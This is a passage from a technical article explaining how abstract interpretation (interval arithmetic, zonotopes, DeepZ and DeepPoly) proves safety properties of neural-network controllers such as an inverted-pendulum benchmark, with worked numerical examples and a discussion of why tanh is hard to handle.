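# Verifying neural-network controllers with abstract interpretation: zonotopes, DeepPoly and the difficulty of tanh

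## Neural controllers in a feedback loop and what a proof about them requires

A neural-network controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system and outputs an action for it. One for a pendulum might take in its angle and speed and return a motor torque. Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error, or by having the network imitate an existing controller. The trained controllers often do well in tests, but good test results leave open whether a controller for a car or a surgical robot will do well from every starting state it may meet, including untested ones.

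Verification tries to close that gap with a mathematical proof. One family of methods computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, then checks that the set contains no unsafe states. These methods are based on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how avionics engineers use the Astrée analyser to rule out run-time errors in programs of up to a few million lines. The methods have been applied to neural networks more recently, and a common complaint is that they break down on networks that contain tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that controllers often use to keep actions within limits.

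### The closed loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant, and describe it by equations of motion

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where x is the state and u is the action. The controller, or policy, is a function π from states to actions. A digital controller doesn't act continuously. It samples the state at regular times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, computes u = π(x(kδ)) at the k-th sample, and keeps that action fixed until the next one. This arrangement goes by the name of zero-order hold, and both *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) build it into their definitions. Plant and controller together make up the closed loop: the action changes the state, and the changed state determines the next action.

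An inverted pendulum makes a good concrete case. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, specify one as a benchmark for a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Its state consists of the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω, and its action is a torque T:

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cω)/(mL²)

The benchmark sets the mass m and the length L to 0.5, the friction c to 0 and gravity g to 1, so the second equation becomes dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T. For positive θ, gravity pushes the pendulum further from upright, and only a negative torque can bring it back. At θ = 1, about 57 degrees, a torque of roughly −0.21 cancels gravity. The controller picks a new torque every 0.05 seconds.

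### What the network computes

A feed-forward network alternates between two kinds of operation. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, z = Wx + b. An activation function then acts on each component of z separately. Without activation functions, a stack of affine layers would collapse into a single affine layer, and the network could only represent flat functions. Three activation functions matter for most of what follows:

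ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The sigmoid climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1; they are the same curve up to scaling, since tanh(z) = 2 sigmoid(2z) − 1. The derivative of tanh has a convenient form,

tanh′(z) = 1 − tanh²(z),

which gives a slope of 1 at z = 0, about 0.42 at z = 1, about 0.07 at z = 2 and less than 0.01 at z = 3. Out there the function is nearly flat, and even a large change of input barely moves the output. This is saturation.

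Some controllers use tanh in their hidden layers, and others use it only at the output. In the competition's docking benchmark, where one spacecraft approaches another, the network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons each, followed by a linear output layer. In the navigation benchmark, where a robot drives around an obstacle, the hidden layers use ReLU and only the final layer uses tanh, which keeps both components of the action between −1 and 1. A verifier therefore has to handle 512 tanh neurons in the first network and two in the second, and there is no reason to expect the networks to be equally hard to verify.

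### Reachable sets and specifications

A proof must specify the set of states the system can start in, called the initial set. For the pendulum this is the rectangle θ ∈ [1.0, 1.175], ω ∈ [0, 0.2]. The reachable set at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time after starting anywhere in the initial set. If the plant is subject to disturbances, the reachable set includes the states reachable under any of them.

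The specification is the property to prove. For the pendulum, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 at every moment from 0.5 to 1 second. Nearly all the starting angles lie outside that range, so the controller has ten control steps to bring the pendulum into it. For the next ten, it must keep the pendulum from falling back out or swinging past upright. This is a safety specification because it defines states that the system must avoid, here any angle below 0 or above 1 in that period. A reach specification defines a goal region where the system must arrive. The navigation benchmark has both, since the robot must stay clear of the obstacle throughout and be inside a goal square after six seconds. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls such combinations reach-avoid specifications, which is the standard name.

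Safety means that the reachable set never touches the unsafe region, and reaching means that the reachable set lies entirely inside the goal at the required time. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), computing the exact reachable set of a nonlinear plant with a neural controller is intractable. Tools instead compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure meets either condition, so does the reachable set within it.

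A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe region to find all the states that could lead into it. This divides the possible starting states into safe and unsafe ones, whereas the forward computation checks one chosen initial set. The methods discussed below work forwards.

### Why not just simulate?

Simulation is by far the most common way to check a complex system, as *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous* (2014) points out, and it is excellent for finding failures. But each run covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, out of uncountably many. A grid over the pendulum's initial rectangle with a spacing of 0.001 in both directions requires 35,376 runs, which together cover none of the rectangle's area. To conclude anything about the states in between, one needs a bound on how far apart neighbouring trajectories can drift, and an argument that uses such a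 bound is again about sets of states.

The number of runs a grid needs also grows quickly with the number of variables. The competition's quadrotor benchmark has twelve state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Using ten grid points for each of those six requires a million runs, and neighbouring points are still almost 0.09 apart.

A less obvious problem is that numerical integration introduces small errors, so a simulated run isn't quite a run of the system. As Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound". CORA, a reachability tool in the competition, first simulates random runs. Because of these errors, when a run violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds before reporting a failure.

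### Computing with sets

Abstract interpretation lets a computer pass infinitely many states through a network at once by working only with sets that have a short description. The allowed descriptions form the abstract domain. In the simplest domain for the pendulum, each element is a list of four numbers, the lower and upper bounds on θ and ω. The concretization function γ maps a description to the set it stands for, so γ(a) is the rectangle of all states within the bounds a.

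Next, each operation h needs a counterpart h♯ that works on descriptions. This is the abstract transformer. It has to satisfy one condition, soundness:

for every description a and every state x in γ(a), the value h(x) lies in γ(h♯(a)).

The output description must include every value that can occur, though it may also include values that never do. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that showing a property holds requires accounting for every behaviour of the network.

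Sound transformers compose, so if h♯ is sound for h and k♯ is sound for k, then applying h♯ and then k♯ is sound for h followed by k. A designer therefore only has to supply sound rules for a few building blocks (affine layers, each activation function, and the arithmetic in the plant's equations), and composing them gives a sound rule for the whole closed loop.

The same reasoning carries a proof through time. Write g for the map that takes the state at one sample to the state at the next. In the discrete-time setting of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this is g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f now gives the next state directly. Let R₀ be the initial set and Rₖ₊₁ = g(Rₖ) the true reachable sets. Choose a description A₀ whose set contains R₀, and compute Aₖ₊₁ = g♯(Aₖ). Then Rₖ ⊆ γ(Aₖ) at every step, by induction. The claim holds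 for k = 0 by the choice of A₀. If it holds for k, then

Rₖ₊₁ = g(Rₖ) ⊆ g(γ(Aₖ)) ⊆ γ(g♯(Aₖ)) = γ(Aₖ₊₁).

The first inclusion holds because a function maps a larger set to a larger set, and the second is the soundness condition.

For a plant that moves in continuous time, the enclosures must cover the states between sampling instants as well as at them, since a pendulum could leave the safe range and come back between two samples. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes a typical arrangement. In each control interval, the method first bounds the controller's output over the current enclosure of the state, then encloses the plant's motion for as long as the action stays fixed.

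The induction gives a guarantee only for the steps the tool has computed. With twenty steps of 0.05 seconds, the guarantee covers only the pendulum's first second.

### What "proved" and "unknown" are worth

A verifier for controllers can return three answers, which Li and colleagues label "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". "Verified" means that the enclosures satisfy the specification. By the induction, they contain the reachable sets, so the system satisfies it too, however crude the enclosures are. "Falsified" requires an actual trajectory that breaks the specification, so tools run a separate search for one.

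"Unknown" is harder to interpret, because a safe controller and an unsafe one can produce the same enclosure. Suppose the specification allows pendulum angles up to 1, and a tool encloses the angle at 0.5 seconds in [0.6, 1.03]. Some starting state may lead to 1.02, in which case the controller is unsafe. Or the true range may end at 0.97, and the rest of the interval is an artefact of the method. Program analysts call the second case a false alarm, and no tool can eliminate false alarms entirely. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) explains that program correctness is undecidable, so an automatic tool that always terminates and is never wrong must fail to prove some true properties. Better methods can reduce the number of such failures, and a tighter enclosure may turn "unknown" into "verified" for a safe controller, but never for an unsafe one.

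When a tool returns "unknown" for a tanh controller, it has not shown that the controller is unsafe or that tanh caused the inconclusive result. The analysis may have lost precision in approximating the plant's equations or in combining the plant with the controller, and the errors may then have compounded from step to step.

"Verified" has limits too, because the proof concerns a mathematical model. Urban and Miné list the usual gaps: many tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic; soundness proofs are mostly done by hand; and the software may have bugs. The equations of the plant are also an assumption. Sometimes the model differs from the stated benchmark in a way that is easy to overlook. For instance, the competition tool immrax supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its results on these benchmarks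 are for a loop without the sample-and-hold.

### Intervals, the simplest domain

The four-number description of the pendulum's state belongs to the interval domain, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and nothing else. Its rules fit in a few lines. To add two intervals, add the lower bounds and add the upper bounds:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].

To multiply an interval by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative. These two rules cover affine layers. For a function h that never decreases, which includes ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, apply it to both ends:

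h♯([l, u]) = [h(l), h(u)].

The cost is about that of running the network twice, which is very little for a statement about infinitely many inputs.

The weakness shows up in the expression x − x. For x in [−1, 1] the answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic computes

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2].

The result is sound, since 0 lies in [−2, 2], but useless. The subtraction rule takes two intervals without any record that both describe the same x, so its result must include the case where one is −1 and the other is 1. This is dependency loss, in which the method treats quantities that vary together as if they varied independently. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* shows the same problem in a tiny network, where one neuron negates the input and another adds the result to the original input. For inputs in [0, 1], the network always outputs 0, but the interval domain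 returns [−1, 1].

Nobody would design a controller to compute x − x. But feedback control is full of partial cancellations, because the whole purpose of the action is to counteract the state that produced it. One step of the pendulum is enough to see the effect. Sasaki and colleagues define a discrete-time version of their benchmarks, in which the next state is the current state plus the time step times its rate of change. For the pendulum that gives

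next θ = θ + 0.05 ω

next ω = ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4 T.

In a made-up example, the controller is a single neuron, T = −tanh(θ + ω), and the system starts in the benchmark's initial set. The sum θ + ω lies in [1.0, 1.375], so the torque lies in [−0.880, −0.762]. The gravity term 0.1 sin θ lies in [0.084, 0.092]. Adding the intervals for ω, the torque term and the gravity term puts the next ω in [−0.268, −0.012]. The true range, which a little calculus gives in this small case, is [−0.238, −0.049]. After one step out of twenty, the interval result is already about 35 percent wider than the true range.

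The extra width comes from combining values that no single state has together. The lower end, −0.268, uses an angular velocity of 0 in the first term, an angle of 1.0 in the gravity term, and an angle of 1.175 with a velocity of 0.2 in the torque.

The intervals for the tanh neuron's output and for gravity were both exact. The error came only from the final addition, which combined torques with states that do not produce them. In the interval domain, then, tanh is no harder than ReLU. The remedy for this dependency loss is to record how the torque varies with θ and ω, which is harder for tanh. Linear expressions can represent an affine layer exactly, and a ReLU exactly when its input stays on one side of zero, but they can only approximate tanh because it is curved.

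## Zonotopes and how they pass through a network

Zonotopes reduce dependency loss by describing every quantity as a linear expression in shared unknowns. Such an expression is an affine form:

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

Here x₀ is the centre, the other coefficients are known numbers, and each εᵢ is a noise symbol, an unknown that can take any value from −1 to 1. A term can move x by at most |xᵢ| in either direction, so x lies within r = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| of its centre. To turn an interval into an affine form, take its midpoint as the centre and half its width as the coefficient of a new noise symbol. The pendulum's initial set becomes

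θ = 1.0875 + 0.0875ε₁

ω = 0.1 + 0.1ε₂.

The two forms use different symbols because any starting angle can occur with any starting velocity. Now take the sum s = θ + ω, which was the input of the one-neuron controller in the earlier example:

s = 1.1875 + 0.0875ε₁ + 0.1ε₂.

Both θ and s contain ε₁, so a larger angle tends to come with a larger sum. The possible pairs (θ, s) fill a slanted parallelogram of area 0.035, while the box around it has area 0.066. Subtracting the forms gives s − θ = 0.1 + 0.1ε₂, which is exactly ω, with the correct range [0, 0.2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.175, 0.375] for the same difference.

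Zonotopes also evaluate x − x exactly. For x in [−1, 1], the affine form of x is ε₁, so x − x becomes ε₁ − ε₁ = 0.

A zonotope is the set of points that several affine forms produce together as the noise symbols take all their values. In vector notation it is

{ c + Gε : every εᵢ in [−1, 1] },

where c holds the centres and each column of the matrix G, called a generator, holds the coefficients of one symbol. In two dimensions this is a polygon, symmetric about its centre, with a pair of parallel sides for each direction in which a generator points. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, draw one with four symbols and eight sides.

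### Affine layers are exact

An affine layer computes z = Wx + b. Substituting the zonotope for x gives

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε,

which is another zonotope over the same noise symbols. Any choice of values for the symbols picks out one input point on the left and the layer's true output for that point on the right. The new zonotope therefore contains every possible output and nothing else, apart from rounding errors.

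The pendulum shows what this is worth in a feedback loop. Replace the tanh controller of the earlier example with T = −0.8 ReLU(θ + ω). The sum θ + ω is always positive here, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and the torque is

T = −0.95 − 0.07ε₁ − 0.08ε₂.

The next angular velocity is ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4T. If the gravity term enters as a plain interval with its own symbol ε₃, the result is

next ω = −0.192 − 0.028ε₁ + 0.068ε₂ + 0.004ε₃.

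The coefficient of ε₂ has dropped from 0.1 to 0.068 because the torque opposes the velocity and the affine forms let the two partly cancel. The next ω therefore lies in [−0.292, −0.092]. The true range is [−0.284, −0.100], so the enclosure is about 9 percent too wide. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.356, −0.028], which is 78 percent too wide. The zonotope's remaining error comes from the gravity term, because the new symbol ε₃ doesn't record that term's dependence on θ.

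### The ReLU rule

Let [l, u] be the pre-activation interval, the computed range of values entering a ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the output has the same affine form as the input, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both results are exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU has a kink inside the interval, so no affine form in the existing symbols can represent the output exactly.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph between two parallel lines. Their verifier, DeepZ, picks the slope λ that makes the enclosed region as small as possible. To find it, look at the difference ReLU(x) − λx for a slope between 0 and 1. It falls from −λl at x = l to 0 at x = 0, then rises to (1 − λ)u at x = u. The lower line therefore passes through the origin, and the vertical gap between the lines has to be the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. A steeper slope increases −λl and decreases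 (1 − λ)u, so the gap is smallest where they are equal:

−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

(Slopes below 0 or above 1 only widen the gap.) At this slope the gap is −ul/(u − l). Half of it is the error radius,

μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

and the output's affine form is

y = λx + μ + με_new.

The line λx + μ lies halfway between the two enclosing lines, and the new noise symbol covers the distance from it to either of them. The region between the enclosing lines is a parallelogram in the input-output plane whose area is the gap times the width u − l. Since the width is fixed, the smallest gap also gives the smallest area.

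Take x = 2ε₁, so that the pre-activation interval is [−2, 2]. Then λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, and

y = ε₁ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₂.

The range of this form is [−1, 2], but a ReLU never returns a negative number, and the true range is [0, 2]. The form equals −1 only when ε₁ and ε₂ are both −1. This cannot happen, because y = ReLU(x) implies ε₂ = 2|ε₁| − 1, so ε₁ = −1 forces ε₂ = 1 and y = 0. The affine form cannot express this dependence between the symbols. Stolfi and de Figueiredo suggest treating the new symbol's coefficient as a measure of the information lost in the step.

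For y alone, the interval rule is tighter than the zonotope here, since it gives the exact range, [0, 2]. But the zonotope can be tighter once the network combines y with other quantities that depend on x. For example, the true range of y − x is [0, 2]. The zonotope gives −ε₁ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, with range [−1, 2], while the intervals give [−2, 4].

The interval result is one of the possible parallelograms, with slope 0. Its area is 8, compared with 4 for the best slope. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) states the ReLU rule for every slope from 0 to 1, since all of them are sound, and uses the minimum-area slope by default. The smallest area at one neuron need not lead to the tightest bound at the end of the network, and a different slope may be better when the property depends mostly on y being non-negative.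 One could instead minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope, but Singh and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation, and the rule could then no longer treat each neuron separately.

### From program analysis to image classifiers

Comba and Stolfi introduced affine forms in *Affine Arithmetic* (1993), partly for use in computer graphics. They expected the higher accuracy to justify the extra computation compared with intervals in many applications. Researchers in static analysis, who prove properties of programs without running them, later turned affine forms into an abstract domain. Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot built an early version into Fluctuat, an analyser that, according to Urban and Miné, avionics engineers use to assess the numerical accuracy of control software.

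In *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot analysed an industrial digital filter that, like a control loop, contains feedback, since it computes each output partly from earlier outputs. The true outputs stay within [−0.20, 1.20], but interval bounds grew without limit. An analysis with general polyhedra, which can represent any convex shape with flat faces, was still running after 24 hours when they stopped it. Affine forms gave the bounds [−3.81, 4.81] in half a second. These bounds are about six times as wide as the true range, but they prove that the outputs stay bounded.

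*A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009), from the same group, explains why a smaller set isn't always better. It considers a function that returns x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise, with x between −1 and 1. One description of the output is y = x + η, where η is a new noise symbol. Another uses a zonotope that fits the possible pairs (x, y) more closely, but describes both coordinates with new symbols unconnected to the original input. If the program then subtracts its input from y, the looser zonotope gives η, which lies in [−1, 1], while the tighter one gives [−3, 3]. For a controller, the equivalent mistake would be to compute a tight enclosure of the possible torques but lose track of which states produce them.

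Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) first applied zonotopes to neural networks in *AI2*. Their analyser, also called AI2, checked whether image classifiers were robust, meaning that every allowed change to an image leaves the predicted label the same. It treated a ReLU as a branch in a program. For each neuron, AI2 split the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is non-negative and a part where it is negative. It kept the neuron's value in the first part, set it to zero in the second, and enclosed both results in a single zonotope.

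Cutting and rejoining are both inexact, because cutting a zonotope with a plane, or taking the union of two zonotopes, usually does not produce a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, had already called the handling of such tests a known drawback of zonotopic methods. In AI2's worked example, a neuron's input ranges over [−2, 2], and after the cutting and joining its output still ranges over [−1, 2]. Gehr and colleagues point out that the analysis therefore could not prove the output non-negative.

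Zonotopes still did far better than intervals. Gehr and colleagues tried to prove 60 robustness properties of a ReLU network with nine layers of 200 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The properties covered ten images, each with six limits on how much the bright pixels could brighten. They proved 11 with intervals and 43 with zonotopes. Analysis with general polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks they tested.

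DeepZ replaced the cutting and joining with the single formula derived above, which made the analysis faster and more precise. Singh and colleagues also supplied rules for the sigmoid and tanh, which AI2 lacked. On a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved substantially more properties than AI2 in less time. It was as precise as Fast-Lin, another verifier of the period, and up to 2.5 times faster.

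The best-known result from that work concerns a ReLU network with 88,500 hidden units. For 97 percent of the test images, DeepZ proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter the label. Only the first 100 test images were used, so this means about 97 proofs, and each image took 133 seconds on average. This was a large network to verify in 2018, but the result depends as much on the network as on the zonotopes. Singh and colleagues had trained it with DiffAI, a method that uses abstract interpretation during training to make the network easier to verify. On a smaller DiffAI network with 34,688 hidden units, the share of images verified was 97 percent for changes of up to 0.1, 79 percent for 0.2 and 37 percent for 0.3. Larger changes cause more real failures, but they also widen the pre-activation intervals, which makes the enclosures looser. These percentages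 alone can't separate the two effects.

### Noise symbols accumulate

An affine form gets longer with every new noise symbol, whereas an interval always takes two numbers to store. In a ReLU network, each neuron whose pre-activation interval spans zero adds a symbol, which is why Singh and colleagues saw running times rise as they allowed larger changes to the images. A tanh neuron adds one whenever its input can take more than one value.

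Müller and colleagues compare how many operations zonotopes and intervals need for a network with L layers of p neurons each. With zonotopes, there can be i × p symbols after i layers, and multiplying the next weight matrix by all the generators takes about i × p³ operations. The total over all layers grows like L²p³, against Lp² for intervals. This is no problem for one pass through a modest controller, but a closed loop runs the controller again at every control step. The docking controller described earlier has 512 tanh neurons, so if a tool kept every symbol, it would have more than 10,000 after twenty control steps, before counting any from the plant's equations.

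Tools therefore replace a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. This is called order reduction, and the order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff (2025) note in *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes* that most methods enlarge the set, as a safety proof requires.

The simplest method puts a box around the least important generators. A small example with two quantities shows how it works:

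x = ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.2ε₃ + 0.1ε₄

y = ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.1ε₃ + 0.2ε₄.

Both quantities range over [−1.4, 1.4], and their difference, 0.1ε₃ − 0.1ε₄, stays within [−0.2, 0.2]. To merge the last three symbols, add up the absolute values of their coefficients for each quantity separately, and give each total a new symbol of its own:

x = ε₁ + 0.4ε₅

y = ε₁ + 0.4ε₆.

Merging leaves three symbols instead of four and doesn't change the ranges of x and y. But their difference is now 0.4ε₅ − 0.4ε₆, which ranges over [−0.8, 0.8], four times the original range. Merging has reintroduced dependency loss in the terms it combined. This loss is easy to miss in a plot of each variable's bounds over time, because it only affects those bounds when a later step combines the variables.

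*Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, by Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, describes how to choose which generators to merge. Each generator's score is the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them, and those with the lowest scores are merged first. A generator along a single axis has a score of zero, and replacing it with an axis-aligned box loses no precision.

They also propose a box that is rotated to fit the zonotope. Their method finds the directions along which the generators vary most, using principal component analysis, and builds the box along those directions. In the example, the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Writing the three small generators in terms of them and again adding absolute values gives

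x = ε₁ + 0.4ε₅ + 0.1ε₆

y = ε₁ + 0.4ε₅ − 0.1ε₆.

ε₁ and ε₅ now affect x and y in the same proportion, so a single symbol with coefficient 1.4 can replace both terms with no further loss of precision. The difference between x and y keeps its exact range of [−0.2, 0.2], but x and y each range over [−1.5, 1.5] instead of [−1.4, 1.4].

Kopetzki and colleagues tested the methods on random zonotopes, reducing each one to as many generators as it had dimensions. In fewer than ten dimensions, the axis-aligned box had on average between one and two times the original volume. But random generators point in all directions, whereas the states of a controlled system often lie close to a line or a plane, which an axis-aligned box fits badly. Müller and colleagues chose the rotated box for their analyser, which applies the same network layer repeatedly and so also accumulates symbols. With regular merging,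 the computation needed for propagation grows like Lp³, linearly rather than quadratically in the number of passes.

### Rounding errors

The arithmetic so far has used exact real numbers, but a computer stores only finitely many digits. For intervals, it is enough to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Affine forms need more care because their coefficients also record how quantities depend on each other.

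Rounding a zonotope's coefficients away from zero can make the enclosure unsound, even though it widens the range of each variable. Let w = 0.34ε₁ and z = (1/3)ε₁ on a computer that keeps two decimal places. Rounding the coefficient of z away from zero gives 0.34, so the computed difference w − z is exactly 0. The true difference is about 0.0067ε₁, so the enclosure omits every possible value except 0.

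Stolfi and de Figueiredo solve this by rounding each coefficient to a nearby number and adding a new noise symbol whose coefficient is at least as large as the operation's combined rounding errors. Ghorbal and colleagues do the same in Taylor1+. DeepZ instead stores each coefficient as a small interval, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up. In the example, z becomes [0.33, 0.34]ε₁. The difference w − z is then [0, 0.01]ε₁, where the interval contains the true coefficient, 0.0067.

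Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The deployed network may well sum a neuron's inputs in a different order from the verifier, or use another rounding mode. Singh and colleagues widen the coefficients by an extra error term to cover these differences. A DeepZ proof therefore applies to the network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic, whereas Fast-Lin's bounds hold only for a network that computes with exact real numbers.

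## DeepPoly and back-substitution

The zonotope rule encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines, so the enclosure can reach below zero even though the output is never negative. Soon after DeepZ, the same group removed the requirement that the lines be parallel. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly, a domain that bounds each neuron from below by one line and from above by another, but requires the verifier to trace every bound back through the network to its inputs.

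### Two linear bounds and an interval

Number the quantities in a network in the order in which the network computes them, with one variable for each neuron's pre-activation value and another for its output. For each variable xᵢ, a DeepPoly element stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound and an interval:

Lᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

The linear bounds may use only earlier variables. The interval must contain every value that the linear bounds allow, so it adds no information, but DeepPoly stores it because the activation rules need the pre-activation interval.

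For an affine layer, both linear bounds are simply the layer's own formula, so the rule is exact. A ReLU y = ReLU(x) is also exact when the interval [l, u] of x lies on one side of zero. If l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the line through the two ends of the graph,

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which is also the upper line of the zonotope rule. For the lower bound there are two natural candidates, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Both always hold, and together with the upper line they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. DeepPoly keeps only one of them, whichever leaves the smaller area:

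- with y ≥ 0, the area is u(u − l)/2
- with y ≥ x, the area is −l(u − l)/2.

DeepPoly therefore uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l, and y ≥ x otherwise. For a neuron with pre-activation interval [−4, 1], the relaxation has area 2.5 with y ≥ 0 and area 10 with y ≥ x, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0. The zonotope's parallelogram has area 4 on the same interval.

If the rule picks y ≥ x, the stored interval for y must start at l rather than 0, because the linear bounds allow negative values, which the interval has to cover.

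### A worked network

Singh and colleagues illustrate the analysis on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both range over [−1, 1]. It has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each:

x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂

x₅ = ReLU(x₃), x₆ = ReLU(x₄)

x₇ = x₅ + x₆, x₈ = x₅ − x₆

x₉ = ReLU(x₇), x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈)

x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1, x₁₂ = x₁₀.

The property to prove is that the first output, x₁₁, is always larger than the second, x₁₂.

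Both x₃ and x₄ range over [−2, 2]. The two candidate lower bounds then leave equal areas, and DeepPoly settles ties in favour of zero:

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1

0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.

Each of these outputs is at most 2, so adding their intervals gives x₇ ≤ 4. But x₅ and x₆ can't both be 2, because that would need x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to equal 2 at the same time. Substituting the linear bounds brings this out:

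x₇ = x₅ + x₆ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2.

Now replace x₃ and x₄ by their own definitions. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving

x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Back-substitution finds an upper bound for an expression by replacing each variable that has a positive coefficient with its upper bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its lower bound. It repeats this until only inputs remain, then inserts their intervals. For a lower bound, it swaps the two choices.

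The analysis handles the rest of the network the same way. The lower bound of x₇ is 0, so the ReLU gives exactly x₉ = x₇. The interval of x₈ is [−2, 2], which gives 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1. Back-substitution then puts x₁₁ in [1, 5.5] and x₁₂ in [0, 2].

These intervals overlap, and subtracting them only shows that x₁₁ − x₁₂ is at least 1 − 2 = −1, which isn't enough to prove the property. The subtraction pairs the smallest value of x₁₁ with the largest value of x₁₂, even though x₁₀ appears in both and raises them together. The analysis had avoided this kind of dependency loss until this last step.

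The remedy is to treat the difference as one more neuron, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and back-substitute from there. In the first step x₁₀ cancels:

x₁₃ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1.

Since x₉ is at least 0, the difference is at least 1, so the property holds for every input. The upper bound on the difference is 4. A controller specification that relates several quantities, such as a limit on the sum of two actions, should therefore enter the analysis as its own expression.

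### Why DeepPoly keeps one lower bound, and what back-substitution costs

Keeping both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x would enclose each ReLU more tightly, but the number of bounds would multiply in the next affine layer. If x₅ and x₆ each had two lower bounds, x₇ = x₅ + x₆ would have four, one for each way of combining them. A sum with p positive coefficients would have 2^p lower bounds, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 inexact ReLUs. A linear programming solver can handle all the constraints without listing the combinations, but it is much slower. In the experiments in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), solving a linear program for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than substitution.

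DeepPoly's computation stays moderate because each neuron has only one lower and one upper bound. In a network of L layers with at most n neurons each, moving a bound back through one layer means multiplying a row of n coefficients by an n × n matrix, which takes about n² operations. Each bound moves back through at most L layers, so each neuron requires on the order of n²L operations. All nL neurons together require on the order of n³L², the same growth as for zonotopes that keep all their noise symbols.

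Back-substitution takes little computation for a controller with two hidden layers, but much more when bounds are traced back through many control steps. Treating twenty steps as one network makes it twenty times as deep, which increases the computation about 400-fold. Singh and colleagues note that an analysis can stop the substitution at any layer and insert the intervals stored there. Stopping at the start of the current control step keeps the computation per step constant, but treats the state variables at that point as independent.

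Verification is also faster if it skips substitutions that can't improve the result. Serre, Müller and colleagues, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, present GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that first tries plain interval analysis. If the interval shows that a ReLU's input has one sign, GPUPoly skips back-substitution for that neuron, because the ReLU rule is already exact and a tighter interval wouldn't change it. GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. The tanh rule is exact only when the input is a single value, so a tighter pre-activation interval nearly always helps and this shortcut rarely applies.

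### DeepPoly compared with zonotopes

A zonotope analysis of the same small network starts with x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. The first two ReLUs add the symbols ε₃ and ε₄, and their sum is

x₇ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄,

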